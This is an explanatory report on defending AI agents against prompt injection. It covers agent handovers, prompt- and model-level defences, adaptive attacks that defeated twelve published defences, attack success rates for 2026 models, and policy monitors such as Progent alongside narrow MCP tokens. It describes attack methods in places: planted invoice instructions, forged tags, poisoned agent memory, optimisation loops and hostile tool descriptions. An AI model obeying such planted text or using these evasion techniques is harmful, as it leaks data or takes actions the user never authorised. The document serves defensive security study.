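An agent can cause harm even if it never sends or changes anything. Surapani and colleagues note that an assistant with access to a calendar, location data, mail and contacts could infer relationships that no single source reveals. They compare this to an old problem in database security, where someone works out a protected fact by combining the answers to several harmless queries. Database defences, such as adding noise to the answers, are hard to apply to an agent that combines text from many different tools.

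Chu's definition is also hard to apply in practice because it depends on an intended scope that often exists only in the user's head. A user who asks an assistant to "find the invoice and put the due date in my calendar" has given it a goal, but hasn't specified which files it may open or whether it may write to the supplier. A person would probably recognise that the job doesn't need the negotiation notes, but ordinary software can't enforce that limit until someone expresses it in a form the software can check. Surapani and colleagues consider limits on combined access one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

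### Passing work to another agent

The office assistant may have no payment tool but may be able to delegate work to a finance agent that has one. If the invoice leads the assistant to ask the finance agent for a payment, the attacker benefits from rights the assistant never had.

Surapani and colleagues explain that limits disappear during such a handover because the first agent usually sends a short description of the subtask instead of everything it has read. Their invoice case lost its read-only limit this way. The finance agent's own credential may also identify the program but not the employee whose request started the work.

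The finance agent could check the request, but Chu observes that agents in this position typically follow the coordinating agent's instructions without independently verifying them. Signing the messages between agents would prevent an outsider from impersonating the assistant. It wouldn't help if the assistant itself was misled, because the signature would correctly show that the assistant had sent the request.

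Chu illustrates the problem with an imagined help-desk agent. A customer's attachment contains a false rule about refunds, which the agent saves in its memory. Weeks later, the agent retrieves the rule while handling another request and passes a summary containing it to a billing agent. The billing agent treats the summary as authenticated context because it came from another agent. Neither agent's log would show anything unusual, since the help-desk agent handled a ticket and the billing agent issued a refund.

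In other cases, the second agent may belong to the attacker. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* covers adversaries who deploy untrusted agents and indirectly control their messages and tool calls through the agents' configuration. If the company connected the office assistant to a third-party finance agent, that agent might misuse the rights it received or send back misleading instructions.

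Authority should therefore narrow at each handover. A helper that summarises an e-mail should be able to read that message but not send a reply. The finance agent is harder to restrict because it needs payment rights for its other work, so the limit has to apply to the particular request.

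## Defences in the prompt and the model, and why they give no guarantee

Planted text could do much less harm if a model always ignored strangers' instructions. Developers have tried to achieve this by marking outside text in the prompt, training models to rank the instructions they receive and running detectors over incoming content. These model-level defences work only if a model reads the text correctly. The most resistant models now withstand nearly all the attacks in public tests, but there are strong arguments that such defences will never stop every attack. Companies need to account for this when deciding what an office assistant may do unsupervised.

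### How the defences work

The easiest defence to add is marking where untrusted text begins and ends. In the invoice job, the assistant's software would put the supplier's e-mail between two tags, and the system prompt would tell the model to treat everything between them as information. Spotlighting is a well-known version of this, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists it among Microsoft's protections. Prompt sandwiching, a related technique, repeats the user's request after the e-mail so that the model doesn't overlook it.

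An outsider who can guess the closing tag can write it in an e-mail, and the rest of the message may then look like part of the prompt. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5* that Anthropic therefore advises developers to put a random identifier in the tags. But anyone who sees a tag can copy it, so this is only one layer of protection. A model may also disregard a genuine tag, because a passage's style can affect how the model treats it more than the tags around it do.

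Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by their source. In a typical instruction hierarchy, the developer's system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks web pages and tool results. The training examples contain conflicts between these levels, and the model learns to follow the higher one. It would then follow the user's request over a sentence in the invoice asking for a contract. It might still accept a false due date, because the date doesn't conflict with anything the user said.

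StruQ, short for "structured queries", uses software to separate instructions from data in the input with reserved tokens. The software deletes those tokens from the data so that an outsider can't forge them. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, including some where the data contains a planted instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to the same poisoned input, so that it prefers the answer that does what the user asked over the one that follows the planted instruction.

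Detectors leave the main model unchanged. Most are small language models that developers train to classify text as safe or unsafe, and if one flags the supplier's e-mail, the software blocks it. Two research designs use a more indirect test:

- **Data Sentinel** asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat it, the text has probably changed what the model is doing.
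- **MELON** runs the agent a second time with a harmless request for a summary in place of the user's request. If the second run produces one of the same tool calls, that call probably came from the content.

Narisetty and colleagues, citing guidance from the security organisation OWASP, point out that prompt injection can also work against a detector built on a model.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

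*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve defences. Their developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Ten of the defences were for prompt injection, and two (RPO and Circuit Breakers) were mainly for jailbreaks. The research team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Earlier tests had mostly used a fixed list of attacks or a general search method with a small budget. Nasr and colleagues let the attacker respond to the defence. Their attacks ran as a loop that generated candidate texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the best ones to produce the next batch. They used four versions:

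- a gradient method, which uses the model's internals to calculate how changes in the text would affect its output
- reinforcement learning, which trained a language model to write better attacks
- a genetic search, in which a language model suggested changes to the most successful texts
- an online contest with more than 500 human participants

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed. Depending on the attack, the attacker could inspect the whole model, see the probabilities it assigned to possible outputs, or see only the final output. The attacker had plenty of computing power.

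| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Fine-tunes the model on separated inputs | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Applies SecAlign's training to agents | 96% |
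| Protect AI | Detects attacks with a classifier | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detects attacks with a classifier | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Detects attacks with Google's own system | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects attacks with a classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks for a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

The percentages come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences, but they show how little the fixed tests had established. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the standard attacks in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace benchmark, and MetaSecAlign 2%.

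Human contestants did even better than the automated methods. On a subset of scenarios and defences, the genetic search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded in every case, despite having only limited information about the systems they were attacking.

Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of the training-based defences to earlier work on image recognition, where training a model on a fixed set of attacks didn't protect it from new ones. Image models became meaningfully more robust only when training generated new attacks against them as they learned. OpenAI has since moved in this direction. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker, trained through self-play, that the company uses to make its other models more robust.

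Detectors failed partly because many successful attack texts looked harmless. If a planted sentence reads like an ordinary office rule, a detector can't flag it without also flagging much legitimate mail. Combining several detectors didn't fix this. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks.

Narisetty and colleagues cite tests in which an adaptive gradient attack succeeded at least 80% of the time against StruQ. The attack succeeded against SecAlign 46% of the time on one benchmark and 88% on another. They also describe a detector called Attention Tracker, which scored perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of the attacks in a different test, and a trivial adaptation let every attack evade it.

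A real attacker may not be able to do any of this. A supplier, for example, can't normally see how a company's assistant responds to thousands of draft e-mails, and one common gradient method takes 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to optimise a string of only 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues say explicitly that they weren't trying to measure how hard each defence is to break.

An attacker can often practise on their own copy of a product before sending anything to the victim. The search attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time even without detailed knowledge of the defence. A company should probably treat these results as a reason to distrust claims of near-zero risk, rather than as a forecast of how often attacks will succeed.

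### Rates for the models of 2026

Some models have become much more resistant since then. The most useful figures come from tests that give the attacker several attempts. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results from Anthropic's July 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. TechFeed reports that the benchmark has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan and British and US government institutes. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had almost perfect scores.

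| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The rate on a single attempt was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September, and its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes.

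OpenAI's newer models have also improved by its own measurements. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol robustness scores of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The indirect score implies that about 2.9% of indirect attacks succeeded. It comes from a different test, so it isn't comparable with the figures in the table.

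Independent results appeared in December 2026, when Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI safety risks. The company also does private evaluations for AI labs, but it says it funds the public ones itself and controls what it publishes. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest success rate for prompt injection, at 2.3% within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that chooses a model on price alone could therefore pick one that fails nearly every scenario.

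The same model can also be safe in one setting and vulnerable in another. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, VentureBeat reported. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attacks succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, shows a similar pattern. Most of its remaining vulnerability on a Gray Swan benchmark was in graphical computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

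The strength of the attacker matters too. VentureBeat reports that single attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with safeguards. Anthropic's newer model is unlikely to be so much worse at coding securely than Opus 4.6, so the difference probably comes from a harder test.

Perhaps the most striking result is Anthropic's report that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, which The Decoder covered in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But even if those scenarios were a random sample of real browser tasks, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers can also invent scenarios that nobody has tested.

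These tests mainly cover planted instructions. The GPT-5.2 agent resisted 99.8% of AgentDojo's ordinary injections, but almost half of the attacks that used forged data succeeded against it. A low success rate for one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence about the other.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, were more likely to succeed when attackers had more attempts. The success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes these figures to a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, while Narisetty and colleagues say they come from a coding test.

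If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

*1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>*

With *p* at 4.7%, this gives the last column below.

| Attempts | Measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The measured rates grow more slowly, so the attempts aren't independent. This would happen if some scenarios were easy to attack and others very hard. For example, if attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time in 63% of the scenarios and never in the rest, the average for one attempt would be 4.7%. Ten attempts would succeed in about 34% of all scenarios, and 100 attempts in about 63%. These figures are very close to what the test found, although other mixtures could fit as well.

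That would help a company whose agent only does tasks in the resistant group, but the company can't easily tell which group its tasks belong to, and an attacker can find out by trying. If the example is roughly right, an agent doing tasks in the vulnerable group would almost certainly fail within 100 attempts.

Claude Opus 5 starts from a much lower rate, but its rate also rises with repeated attempts, from 0.2% for one to 2.0% for fifteen. If the attempts were independent, the rate for fifteen would be about 3.0%.

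An attacker can also send one attempt to each of many victims. The expected number of successes is then the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. If the 0.2% rate applied to real mailboxes, an attacker could e-mail 10,000 assistants at almost no cost and expect about 20 successes.

### Why a database query is easier to protect

Willison hoped that the fix for SQL injection, the parameterised query, could be adapted to language models. A parameterised query keeps the command separate from the visitor's text. This works because SQL has a grammar, so the database's parser can apply the same rules every time to determine which words are commands and which are values. Narisetty and colleagues argue that natural language has no such grammar. The sentence "Send the contract to the new lawyers" may be an order, a quotation from someone else's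 e-mail or a line in the minutes of a meeting. A model that can follow instructions will have some tendency to follow them wherever they appear.

Older security problems suggest that this difference matters. In cross-site scripting, for example, a visitor's comment on a web page contains code that other people's browsers then run. Web developers contained the problem by encoding comments so that browsers display them as text, and by restricting where a page may load code from. Both structural measures worked better than trying to recognise malicious input.

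Like a parameterised query, StruQ keeps instructions and data apart. It does this with reserved tokens, and the software can enforce where they appear. But the software can't make the model treat the text after them as data, because the model has only learned from examples to usually ignore instructions after a certain token. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that current models don't maintain a usable separation between instructions and data, and that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably produced one.

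According to the blog SuperAlign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also doubts that changes to the model alone will ever eliminate prompt injection, because current designs give a model no dependable way to distinguish data from instructions. Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI, which has more reason to be optimistic, as acknowledging in December 2025 that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

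This argument is strong evidence against a guarantee, but it doesn't set a limit on how low the attack success rate can go. People read natural language too, and most office workers would not send the company's contracts to a supplier because a sentence in an invoice told them to. Companies employ them even though they are sometimes fooled. The argument also depends on how today's models work, and a future architecture might keep the two kinds of text apart.

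### A rule that sees only the text

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt offer a more formal argument in Conflux, their access-control design for agents. They call a defence model-level if it uses only the user's request and information that the model represents or produces to decide whether to allow an action.

Suppose the office assistant reads a note asking it to send a contract to a new law firm. In one run the note was written by the finance director, who has permission to send contracts, and in another by a stranger who doesn't. The model's input is identical in both runs.

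A deterministic rule must give the same answer in both runs, because they differ only in who wrote the note and the rule has no access to that fact. It therefore either allows the stranger's request or blocks the finance director's. Software that records authorship could distinguish the two runs.

The paper's first proposition concludes from this that, under worst-case model behaviour, no such rule can guarantee that it never admits an unauthorised action. A rule that refuses everything can guarantee this, as the paper acknowledges elsewhere, so the proof only excludes a rule that stops every unauthorised action while still allowing the authorised ones. Adding randomness wouldn't help, because a randomised rule would admit the stranger's request as often as the director's.

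The proof also assumes the two inputs are identical, but in practice they often aren't. A mail tool normally gives the model the sender's address, which would differ between the director and the stranger. A model that always read the address correctly and knew what each sender was allowed to do could make the right decision.

Conflux deals with this objection by assuming the worst case, in which the model may ignore the address or propose any action at all. This assumption is far too pessimistic for Claude Opus 5. The attacker failed in 98% of cases even with 15 attempts, and a model that behaved arbitrarily would be useless for finding invoices.

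But it is hard to base a guarantee on anything weaker. Nobody can list all the texts that would make a particular model misbehave, and an adaptive attacker searches for them. Choi and colleagues' study of forged e-mail senders shows that a model may misread who wrote a message even when the mail server has recorded the sender correctly.

A system designed for the worst case also refuses some harmless actions, as Conflux does with a due date from an honest supplier. It therefore makes sense to assume the worst case selectively. A company could rely on a measured rate for calendar entries, which the user can easily correct, and plan for the worst case when the agent can make payments or send out confidential files.

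### What the model still has to do

Model-level defences prevent real attacks, though there is no guarantee that they will prevent all of them. The payment scam that Zscaler found on the web used a simple technique, and 22 of the 26 models Zscaler tested did not pay. On Gray Swan's benchmark, nearly two-thirds fewer attacks succeeded against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8 at 15 attempts. Such defences could mean far fewer incidents for a company whose agents read thousands of outside messages every day.

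The remaining risk is not negligible. PYMNTS describes an earlier Anthropic result, in which an adaptive attacker succeeded 1% of the time, as a "meaningful risk". It also reports that Microsoft combines prompt hardening and detectors with FIDES, a system that tracks where data came from and enforces limits outside the model.

Rules outside the model also have a gap, described in the second proposition in Conflux. Suppose one user asks the assistant to put an invoice's due date in the calendar, and another asks for its delivery date. The same people influence both tasks and the same permissions apply, so the rules would allow either entry in either case. Software that knows only who influenced an action and what they may do can't tell which entry the user wants. Something has to interpret the request, and at present that is usually the model.

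This gap matters for security as well as convenience. Conflux would not stop the attack in which a colleague's planted note made the assistant forward a contract. The attack might be stopped by a model that detected that forwarding the contract didn't match the user's request, or by a user who saw the message before it was sent.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt therefore describe a mixed defence, in which software outside the model decides which actions are allowed and the model chooses among them. They don't claim that every good design separates these roles so clearly. In the invoice job, even if the company took away the assistant's sending tool, it would still want a model that resists injection, because the assistant has to work out which date on the invoice is the right one.

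## Checking each tool call against a policy, with narrow credentials

Removing the office assistant's sending tool would stop instructions in an invoice from making it forward a contract, but the assistant may need that tool for its next task. The company can instead use two ideas that are about fifty years old. Ordinary software can check each tool call against a policy for the current task, and the company can give the assistant credentials that cover little more than the task needs.

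### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported that no commercial system could do this safely if one of the users was malicious. The study recommended building systems around a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, another program or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

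- nobody can tamper with it
- the system invokes it on every access, without exception
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely

A Honeywell system that Anderson discussed failed all of them. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the system suspended that check while the operating system worked on the user's behalf. Treating the operating system as the monitor didn't help, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely, and testers had broken into it several times.

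Anderson also doubted the value of hiring teams to attack a system. If a team failed, the owner would learn only that this team hadn't found a way in. The low success rates of attacks on recent models have the same weakness as evidence.

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight design principles, three of which apply directly to agents. One of these, least privilege, means every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone misuses a privilege.

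Complete mediation means the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. A reusable approval in a coding agent is a remembered result of this kind.

Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. If someone forgets to grant a permission, a user soon notices that something doesn't work. In a system that allows access by default, a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

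### Where the check goes in an agent

The software should check each tool call after the model proposes it and before executing it. Software can't reliably judge the model's free-text reasoning, but it can compare a tool call's name and parameters with rules. Surapani and colleagues argue that the system should decide at this point whether to allow each call, including calls that only read data, rather than rely on a broad credential that the agent received when it started.

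Anderson's requirements still apply. An agent that can edit its own policy file could tamper with the monitor. If a built-in tool bypasses the monitor, the monitor doesn't check every call. And if the monitor is itself a language model, nobody can test it completely, so the final decision should come from fixed code.

### How Progent works

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a monitor of this kind for AI agents. Its policy is a list of rules. Each rule either allows or forbids calls to one tool, and it can set conditions on the parameters. For the invoice job, two rules might be enough:

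| Effect | Tool | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Search mail | The sender is the supplier's known address |
| Allow | Add calendar event | The calendar is the user's own, the title is "Invoice due", there are no guests or notes, and it is an all-day event within the next 90 days |

Conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, check a list's length or match a pattern of text. Progent checks a call as follows:

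1. It collects the rules for the tool that the call names.
2. It puts the rules that forbid calls before the rules that allow them.
3. It inserts the call's actual parameters into each rule's conditions and applies the first rule whose conditions hold.
4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

Because of the last step, the policy above doesn't need to mention sending mail. When Progent blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message. By default it returns a message that gives the reason and repeats the user's task, so the agent can carry on.

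Writing such a policy by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model writes it. The model receives the user's request and the definitions of the available tools before the agent reads any e-mail or web page.

For some tasks the first policy is too narrow. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to do the jobs listed in an e-mail from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that e-mail. In it, Alice asks for a Slack message summarizing recent mail, so the agent needs three more tools. After the agent looks up the right Slack account, the policy model restricts messages to that account. One of the recent e-mails then turns out to contain a planted request to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

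That request could mislead the policy model too. Progent therefore splits each update into stages. The model first decides whether the latest tool call might require a new policy, without seeing what the tool returned. It reads the result and proposes a change only if the answer is yes.

An SMT solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, then compares the two policies. Let *A(P)* be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only if

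*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*

which means that the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink:

*A(P<sub>0</sub>) ⊇ A(P<sub>1</sub>) ⊇ A(P<sub>2</sub>) ⊇ ...*

Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. In the Slack example, adding the three tools needs approval, but restricting the recipient doesn't. If the planted request led the policy model to add a tool for sending mail, that addition would also need approval.

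The guarantee covers only whether a change expands the policy, so a wrong change can still pass. Suppose the policy allows Slack messages to anyone, and a forged record leads the model to restrict them to the attacker's account. The solver would accept this change automatically, because the old policy already allowed messages to that account.

### What Progent's developers measured

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios and five attack templates. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy model.

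| Benchmark | Set-up | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | No defence | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo | First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | A human reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |
| ASB | No defence | 70.3% |
| ASB | Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 3.9% |
| ASB | Rules written by hand | 0% |

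In the reported results, the agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it on both benchmarks. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the policy updates were expansions.

The main results, 1.0% and 3.9%, come from runs in which the software approved every policy expansion the model proposed. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to imitate a careless user. Monotonic confinement therefore offered no protection in those runs. The results mostly show that GPT-4o wrote good policies and that fixed code enforced them.

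The 0% with human review also depends on Shi and colleagues' assumption that the reviewer has strong security awareness, would never allow payments to just any recipient, and would reject a malicious address. Many office workers would be less careful.

Two other choices affect the AgentDojo figures. Non-sensitive tools that only read data were allowed for every task, so the test restricted reading less tightly than the invoice policy above would. Shi and colleagues also left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel, because Progent isn't meant to stop them.

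The check still helps when the agent's model is already fairly resistant. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, Progent reduced attack success from 6.8% to 0.5%. Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks on the policy model, including text that told it to allow every tool, which raised the success rate only slightly. Progent's developers ran these tests themselves, on models from 2024 and 2025, but Narisetty and colleagues have since tested Progent independently.

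### Tokens that work in one place

A monitor like Progent runs on the agent's side. If a call gets past it, a narrow token provides another check, which runs on a computer the agent doesn't control.

In MCP, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an authorization server issues the token, and a separate MCP server checks that the token is valid for that server and applies the token's scopes and any local policy. The agent's software receives a delegated token, which lets it act for the user without knowing the user's password.

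Each token should also have an audience, the one server it is for. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the agent's software to name that server both when it asks for the user's authorization and when it requests the token. The server must reject any token issued for a different server, and it must not pass tokens on. If the company connects the assistant to a dishonest currency converter, the converter's operator can't use the token it receives to read the company's mail.

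The protection depends on the authorization server, which MCP doesn't control. According to the security rules in Model Context Protocol (2026), a token has a fixed audience only if that server supports it. Under a related rule in the list of changes in Model Context Protocol (2026), the agent's software must not reuse its own identifying credentials with a different authorization server.

### How scopes grow during a task

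Under MCP's rules, the agent's software should request only the scopes it needs. When the software first contacts a server without a token, the server should refuse the request and list the scopes it requires. If the server doesn't list any, the software requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only what basic use requires, but the server's operator decides what goes on it.

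If a later call needs more access, the software should request a new token that covers the new scopes and all those it requested before. This spares the user from approving the same access repeatedly, but the token's permissions tend to accumulate. An assistant that reads mail, then writes to the calendar and finally sends one message may end up with a token for all three, though each step needed only one of those permissions.

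Tokens can also expire. *What is MCP authorization?* (2026), a guide from WorkOS, which sells login software, describes MCP's tokens as short-lived replacements for passwords and long-lived keys. A thief who copies such a token can use it only until it expires. A short lifetime does less to stop a hijacked agent. If the agent's software holds a refresh token, which is used to obtain new access tokens, it would attach a fresh access token to the attacker's next call.

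The strictest approach is to issue permission for one action at a time. In the invoice job, the software would get a token for reading mail, discard it after the search, and get another for adding the calendar event. An injected request to delete mail would fail at either step. MCP servers may determine the required scopes from a call's parameters, which would suit this approach, but the rule about keeping earlier scopes works against it.

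Even when each token permits only one action, something other than the model must decide which action to allow next. If the software obtained a token for whatever call the model proposed, a hijacked agent would get every token it asked for. The software should request the token only after the call has passed the policy check.

### Why the user's login shouldn't open everything

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use the login of the person who started it. An agent on an employee's computer may get this access by default, because MCP tool servers there should take their credentials from the local environment. If that environment contains the employee's general access key, an agent asked to find one invoice has permission to do everything the employee can do.

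A login establishes who started the agent, but not why. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether it is allowed. An agent can prove its identity and still not be authorized to forward a contract.

Using one key for both purposes also makes an attack harder to investigate and stop. The mail server's log would record the employee as the sender of the contract, and the company couldn't cut off the assistant without locking out the employee. If the assistant has its own identity, and its tokens record whom it is working for, the log can identify both the assistant and the employee, and the company can revoke only the assistant's access.

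### Counting what a hijacked assistant could do

Suppose the employee has 10,000 messages, 2,000 files and 500 calendar events. Twelve of the messages are from the supplier, whose address the company already has on file. An attacker has used planted text to take full control of the assistant, whose tools can do anything its token permits. The table compares the user's full token, a token limited to reading mail and writing to the calendar, and that limited token combined with the two rules from the invoice policy.

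| Action | Full token | Narrow token | Narrow token and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a message | 10,000 | 10,000 | 12 |
| Delete a message | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Read, change or delete a file | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Change or delete a calendar event | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Add a calendar event | No limit | No limit | 90 |
| Send a message | No limit | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 27,000, plus unlimited new messages and events | 11,000, plus unlimited new events | 102 |

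The narrow token rules out most of the destructive actions, but it still gives access to the whole mailbox and may not prevent a leak. If the calendar service e-mails invitations to guests, the assistant could read a salary letter, copy it into the notes of a new event and invite a stranger. The policy prevents this by allowing no guests or notes, a restriction that no scope for calendar writing would impose.

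With the rules in place, the assistant can read twelve messages and add an event on any of 90 dates, for a total of 102 distinct calls. It could still fill the calendar with copies by repeating calls, since each rule applies to one call at a time. The total is also only a rough measure of the danger, because a deleted contract would count the same as a wrong calendar entry. But a person could review all 102 calls, and they are fairly harmless.

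### One denied call

Suppose the supplier's e-mail contains the planted sentence and the model acts on it. The call then goes through these steps:

1. The model generates a call to the mail-sending tool, with a stranger's address as the recipient and a contract as the attachment.
2. The assistant's software passes the call to the monitor before contacting the mail server.
3. The monitor looks for rules about sending mail, finds none and blocks the call.
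4. The monitor adds an entry to the audit record.
5. The model receives an error message with the reason and a reminder of the user's task. It then generates the calendar call, which the policy allows.

Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call using seven pieces of information. These also make a good audit record once the monitor adds its decision.

| Part of the record | Entry for the denied call |
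|---|---|
| Principals | The employee, the company and the office assistant |
| Operation | Send a message |
| Target | The company's mail server |
| Parameters | An unknown outside recipient, with a contract attached |
| Delegated scope | Find the supplier's invoice and add its due date |
| Time and session | 10:42, during the invoice task |
| Provenance | The assistant had just read the supplier's e-mail |
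| Decision | Denied, because no rule allows sending mail |

Anyone who reads this entry can find the e-mail and check whether other employees received it. The monitor has to keep the record where the agent can't reach it. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a clever attacker who has broken into a system can erase the traces stored there.

If the call got past the monitor, it should still fail because the narrow token has no scope for sending mail. But MCP's rules for missing scopes could then lead the software to ask the employee for permission to send mail, and the employee might approve it. The rules also let the software handle the refusal in other appropriate ways, so the company could set the software to request only scopes that the task's policy covers.

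### Who writes the policy?

Fixed code can enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. If a model writes the policy, the system depends on a model's judgement again. Narisetty and colleagues note that this makes it harder to meet Anderson's requirement that people can verify the monitor.

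Relying on the model at this point is still better than relying on it later, because it writes the first policy before reading the supplier's e-mail, so text in the invoice can't influence it. If the policy leaves out a permission the task needs, the task fails and the user finds out quickly. An unnecessary permission is more dangerous because the task still succeeds, so nobody has a reason to check the policy.

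A poisoned tool could get round this precaution. Progent's policy model reads the tool definitions along with the user's request, and Shi and colleagues treat everything it reads at this stage as trusted. A hostile MCP server writes its own tool descriptions, so it might be able to influence the policy before the agent makes any calls. The ASB results suggest that hostile tools can be hard to recognize. Most of the failures there involved attack tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools, and Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

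A company can limit the damage with its own fixed rules, such as forbidding the assistant from ever sending contracts outside the organisation. Progent applies these rules before the policy for the task, and the model can't override them. Such rules work best for actions that are wrong in every task and do little about actions that are wrong only in some.

### Tasks whose needs nobody knows in advance

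A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug can't list the files it will need, because finding the relevant files is part of the job. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that policies often have to change while the agent works. An attacker may have written the text that prompts such a change.

They criticise Progent for giving its policy model unrestricted outside text. The solver partly addresses this problem, because a misled policy model can propose an expansion but can't approve one. But the solver can't distinguish a useful expansion from a malicious one. In the Slack example, Alice's list of jobs and the stranger's planted request both arrive by e-mail, and both lead to a request for more tools. Somebody has to tell them apart, and a tired user may approve both.

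AgentDojo is a weak test of this problem. Xiang and colleagues report that only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy, which may explain why the first policy alone did so well and why so few updates needed approval. An agent that fixes software would probably request approval much more often.

Xiang and colleagues suggest using a model to judge proposed changes, but showing it only a short, structured description of each change and none of the outside text. A sentence planted in that text would then be much less likely to influence the judge. They also think some cases will always need a person. For example, if the agent proposes installing a software package that an online guide recommends, the package may look relevant and still be malicious, and people also install such packages by mistake.

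### Harm within the rules

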